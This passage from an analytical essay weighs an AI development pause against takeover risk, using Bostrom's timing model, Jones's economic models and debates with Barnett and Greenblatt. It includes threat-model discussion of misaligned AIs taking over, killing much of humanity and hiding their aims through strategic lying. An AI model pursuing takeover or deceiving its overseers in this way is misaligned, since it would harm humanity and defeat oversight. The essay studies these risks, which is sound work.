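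Barnett offered a thought experiment to test how strong this attachment is. In one scenario, everyone alive gets 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans replaces them. He suspected most people would choose the first. They probably would, but that scenario guarantees that the successors are sentient, which is much of what people doubt about AI. He also noted that people save little for distant generations. A commenter replied that one person's savings can't noticeably affect whether humanity survives, and that a better test would be a vote on trading a few years of life for a lower risk of extinction.

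A commenter who favours satisfying preferences also argued that living people strongly want humanity to continue, while AIs that don't exist have no preferences and are not harmed if nobody creates them. Another participant replied that this argument works only if the alternative is an empty world. If either people or AIs will populate the future, even someone who sees no value in creating happy beings should care which population would have fewer frustrated desires. That objection seems right, so the answer still depends on *v*.

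### Time to find out

If we don't know *v*, we could use a pause to learn more about it. A commenter argued to Barnett that if we need studies of what AIs want before we can compare the two futures, we should delay our replacement until those studies are done. It is already hard to tell what an AI is thinking, and it will get harder as AIs become better at strategy and lying. Barnett answered that if AIs would do more good than people, the delay would be a mistake because it would entrench human control.

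A short pause to learn the retained share, *v*, can be worthwhile even if a full pause without learning is not. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A twelve-year pause would cut the takeover risk from 20% to 10%, with nearly all of the reduction coming at the end, and each year of pause would lose half a percent of the future's value. Going ahead immediately keeps 0.90 of that value on average, while the full pause keeps 0.94 × 0.95, or 0.893, so going ahead is slightly better if nothing can be learned. Now suppose that one year of study would reveal *v*. If *v* is 1, people end the pause and keep 0.995. If *v* is 0, they continue for the other eleven years and keep 0.94 × 0.90, or 0.846. The average is 0.92, which is better than going ahead immediately, because the year of study loses only 0.005 if *v* is 1 and leads to a gain of 0.046 if *v* is 0.

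Economists call this a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, summarises the general result that a firm facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually require more than a positive expected return before committing. A takeover is about as irreversible as an outcome can be, so going ahead should have to beat a pause by some margin, which it doesn't in this example.

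The example assumes that the study succeeds. If it might fail, and people would then go ahead a year late, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 18%. That is optimistic for research on whether machines are conscious, and even more so if the open question is a moral one. The study is also useful only if its result could change the decision. Someone who is sure that *v* lies between 0 and 0.3 gains nothing in this example from learning its exact value, because the twelve-year pause is better than going ahead throughout that range.

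*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on what can be lost in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. An AI pause may fail all three conditions. A country that pauses alone may not be the one that decides when to resume. A permanent ban, or a war during the wait, could lose nearly everything. And it is hard to imagine a government lifting a ban because scientists had found that misaligned AIs would be excellent successors. If the pause would continue whatever anyone learned about *v*, the learning has no value for that decision.

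Waiting without running experiments may teach little about *v*. The company in the study can watch other firms' technology improve while it waits, but if nobody builds stronger AI, there are no such improvements to watch. The company also learns about its own needs by running small pilots. The equivalent for *v* would be experiments on contained systems during the pause.

Gan shows that doing safety research first isn't always best, because stronger models may make the research more productive and early findings may go out of date as the systems change. The same trade-off probably applies to research on *v*. Findings about the goals or feelings of today's models may not apply to the ones that could take over, and by the time those exist it may be too dangerous to study them.

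Even if nothing is learned during the pause, people who stay in control can still decide later to hand the future to AIs, whereas AIs that have taken over are unlikely to hand it back. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, so that its average is 1.05 and no pause looks worthwhile. If people in control would discover that *v* is 2 half the time when it is, and would then choose such AIs as successors, a human-directed future in that case is worth 1.5 instead of 1. The average human-directed future is then worth 1.25, *v* falls to 0.84 (1.05/1.25), and a pause can be worthwhile again.

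*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes the claim that we should prevent extinction because our descendants can always choose to stop if the future turns out badly. It argues that in the worst futures, people would have neither the power nor the motive to stop. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's point that if settlers leave for other stars before people have reflected together, the distances may prevent them from ever agreeing on anything again. These arguments weaken any forecast that people would use the option well. They don't put AI takeover on an equal footing with human control, since the post includes a future under misaligned AI among the cases in which nobody could change course.

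## What if only people alive today count?

The retained share, *v*, describes what AIs would do with the universe after a takeover. It drops out of the calculation if only people alive today count, because someone who died in the takeover would be no better off if the AIs filled a galaxy with contented machines rather than paperclips. The calculation then depends on whether people alive today would survive, how well they would live afterwards, and whether they would die of something else while waiting for safer AI.

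The interests of people alive today can also settle the question for people who care about the distant future. The cosmic gain from lower risk is Δ*p*(1 − *v*), which approaches zero as *v* approaches 1. But *v* doesn't change how bad it is for living people to be killed in a takeover or to die of cancer during the pause. Barnett thinks we are about equally ignorant of whether AIs or people would build the better civilisation, so he bases his judgement on the effects on living people.

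### Who survives a takeover

Let *s* be the share of living people who would survive a takeover and live as well as they would have with aligned AI. Someone who survived with a life half as good counts as half a person. The short formula then keeps its shape, with *s* in place of *v*:

T\* ≈ Δp(1 − s) / c

The annual loss, *c*, is now the fraction of living people who die each year and whom advanced AI would have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of eight billion people. He assumes that about 0.07% of people would still die each year after AI has transformed medicine. The difference is about 0.7%, so each percentage point of risk reduction justifies a pause of about 1.4 years at *s* = 0 and 0.7 years at *s* = 0.5. To be justified, a ten-year pause has to reduce risk by about seven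 percentage points at *s* = 0 and fourteen at *s* = 0.5.

If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt would expect them to kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25% chance of complete extinction, though these are rough guesses. The AIs might kill people to win power, because they wanted to, or as a side effect of covering the Earth with industry. He thinks the last is the most likely route to extinction. But the AIs would lose very little by sparing people. Moving everyone into shelters would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, losing them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. AIs that cared slightly about humans, or expected some other civilisation to reward them, might therefore spare people.

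One critic answered that a billionth of everything is still a lot. By Ord's count of reachable galaxies, it is about twenty galaxies, and an AI that only mildly liked having people around might prefer to keep those galaxies for itself. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cared enough to use a billionth of its resources on people, however much it had. He described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

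On Bostrom's figures, *s* is at most about 0.5, and only if survivors do as well as they would have with aligned AI. If the AIs gave them shelter but only present-day medicine, they might each live another 40 years instead of the 1,400 he thinks possible, and *s* would be about 0.014. That drop in *s* would lengthen the break-even pause for one percentage point only from 0.7 to 1.4 years. Disagreement about *s* therefore matters far less than disagreement about *v*, unless the survivors would be miserable. If their lives would be as bad as the alternative is good, so that *s* averaged −1, the same percentage point would justify a pause of nearly three years.

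### Risky surgery

Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves what he calls the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, for later work. He also sets aside "arcane" matters such as aliens, simulations and the moral status of digital minds. Within those limits, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Building superintelligence is like an operation that might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die, and a better surgeon may or may not turn up in time. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

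His first calculation ignores timing and compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He notes that the tolerable chance of *misalignment* is higher, because a takeover might not kill everyone. In terms of *s*, even a certain takeover would give a higher life expectancy than never launching if more than 3% of people survived it and could expect to live the full 1,400 years.

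Almost nobody proposes never building it, so the timing model is more useful. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Write *k* for that rate in continuous form, *m*₀ for the yearly chance of death before superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ for the chance afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

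t\* = (1/k) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
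| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little. The formula also implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), whatever its starting level. This threshold is 3.4% if safety research cuts the risk by half each year, 19% if it cuts it by a tenth, and 69% if it cuts it by a hundredth.

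Bostrom then adds features that lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens this to about eleven years, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add but barely affects the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to just under seven years. Making it a thousand times as good would not reduce the delay much below three and a half years, because the years before the launch would already count for almost nothing compared with the chance of living to see a successful one.

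He also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. When he uses a figure from health economics to give later years of life less weight than earlier ones, the delays get somewhat longer but follow the same pattern.

The model makes waiting look much worse than it is because it assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people will die next year, about three times the real figure. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so fewer people would die during a short pause than the model assumes. With a death rate of 1% a year, a little above today's because the people now alive would be getting older, the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year is nearly nine years instead of eight months.

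### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately while researchers have only weaker systems to study, then in a burst once they can test a superintelligent system itself and use it to help with the work. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first weeks or months of that burst, then 25% a year for about a year, and eventually only 2% a year. The best pause therefore comes after developers can build superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, and it usually lasts months or a few years. In many of the scenarios it's also worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

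Test results could shorten or lengthen the wait. In a further model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers run a new test each time they cut its risk by another fifth. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. In most cases the launch comes within a year or two.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving extra weight to the worst off brings the date forward. Someone with grandchildren may prefer to wait longer for their sake, while a young person may prefer an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

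He stresses that none of this supports a particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause for safety work while it is ahead, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced international ban has no such limit. If each new group of leaders is young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each may postpone the launch again.

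### The argument on LessWrong

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a discussion site where many regular writers worry about extinction from AI. The replies were often hostile.

One commenter objected that life-years leave out much of what living people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to keep living in a world they understand. Another thought the choice of moral framework had settled the answer in advance, because humanity should clearly gamble if only the lifespans of the present generation matter and only AI can extend them. He compared this stance to being willing to kill anyone who stood in the way of a personal goal.

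Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the stance as a complete view. He thinks it may be one component of a better view, or one faction in a moral parliament, and that working out each component separately helps. He also said governments usually act on an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries and often leave debts for future generations. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out after everyone now alive has had a happy life. He said practically any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe.

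The critic seems right about what most people want. To estimate how much this would matter, one commenter reworked the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from nine years to nearly 20, which cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Several people also objected that the model leaves out other ways to avoid death, such as anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but he doubted that it would come soon, because few people choose cryonics and longevity research has been slow. The paper does consider a sudden drop in mortality but, as one critic complained, it puts no probability on that happening without superintelligence.

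Some commenters thought the worst outcome would be for a few powerful people to control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which they considered worse than death. Like any human tyranny, this would lower the value of a successful launch rather than lowering *s*.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of doom to mean the expected fraction of people killed. On that reading, the first calculation favours killing 97% of humanity today if the other 3% would then live 1,400 years each, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years and the average person now has 40 left. Most people would find that horrifying. Someone in the thread replied that the calculation was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. Still, the example shows how much the result depends on adding up years of life without considering who gets them.

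### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes and longer lives. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. Unlike Bostrom, he counts people born later, though he discounts the future by about 1% a year.

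His answer depends mostly on risk aversion, the coefficient that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of welfare whether they are rich or poor. At 2 or more, even infinite consumption cannot raise welfare above a fixed ceiling. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting, including for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite immediately.

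| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption. Jones points out that this limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying and so are in the same units. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people with a coefficient of 3 should then accept a one-in-four chance of extinction.

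Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. Without medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would forfeit an endless future. With medical gains, it can exceed 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. In Jones's simple version, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would therefore accept a 50% risk of extinction.

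These limits assume that everyone dies in the bad outcome. If half the population survived, and they and their descendants did as well as they would with aligned AI, the acceptable risk of takeover would double. The limits also leave out the option of waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety research can reduce the risk no further, and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to cover pauses, but in August 2025 reported an error in the code behind the table of best pause lengths. The corrected code found that pausing was best in some cases that the original code had missed.

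Someone who cares only about living people can favour spending heavily on safety and still oppose a long delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of $10 million that American policymakers typically place on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. He ran 10 million simulations with different guesses about the risk and how far spending could reduce it. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income if future generations count for nothing, and 18.4% if a future population of the same size also counts. In a third of the simulations that ignored future generations, the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. If such spending made safety research faster, a given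 pause would remove more risk.

### Giving weight to both

Many people care about both those alive today and the distant future, and these concerns can conflict over a ten-year pause that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point. With *s* = 0.5, the pause makes about 7% of living people miss the long lives that AI would have given them, while the lower takeover risk saves the equivalent of 0.5%, for a net loss of 6.5%. If physical waste is the only cosmic loss counted, the pause gains nearly 1% of the cosmic future at *v* = 0, 0.1% at *v* = 0.9, and less than a millionth of 1% at *v* = 0.999999. A person who cares about both needs an exchange rate to add these effects together.

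One option is to count years of life and give each year lived by a future person some fraction of the weight of a year lived by someone alive today. Eight billion people with 1,400 years each have about 10¹³ years at stake. The smaller estimate in Bostrom's 2003 paper, 10²³ people at a time, gives 10³² years if that population lasts a billion years. The other option is to score the whole cosmic future as 1 if it goes well, score the prospects of everyone alive today the same way, and divide the weight between the two. The table shows how much weight the cosmic future needs under each option to outweigh the loss to living people.

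| Retained share (*v*) | Weight of a future year of life, compared with a living person's | Share of the total weight, if each side scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 87% |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 98.5% |
| 0.999999 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.99999% |

On the first option, the cosmic future dominates at almost any *v*. Even at *v* = 0.999999, living people prevail only if a person values a future year at less than a trillionth of a present one. On the second, living people prevail unless nearly all the weight is on the cosmic future. The two columns differ because of whether value keeps adding up as the number of future people grows, not because of anything about AI. Someone who wants humanity to continue, but doesn't think a billion inhabited galaxies are a billion times better than one, is closer to the second column.

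The conflict between living people and the cosmic future shrinks as the pause removes more risk. If the same pause removed ten percentage points, the cosmic future would need only 17% of the weight in the second column at *v* = 0, and 67% at *v* = 0.9. If it removed more than about fourteen points, living people would gain from the pause too. On Lifland's estimate of a 47-point reduction, they gain a great deal, so the exchange rate no longer matters.

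Background risk can also end the conflict between living people and the cosmic future by making a pause bad for both. At a background risk of one in 10,000 a year, a ten-year pause loses 0.1% of the cosmic future. Cutting misalignment risk by one percentage point gains the same 0.1% at *v* = 0.9. If misaligned futures would keep more value than that, this pause is a net loss for both living people and the cosmic future, whatever weight each receives.
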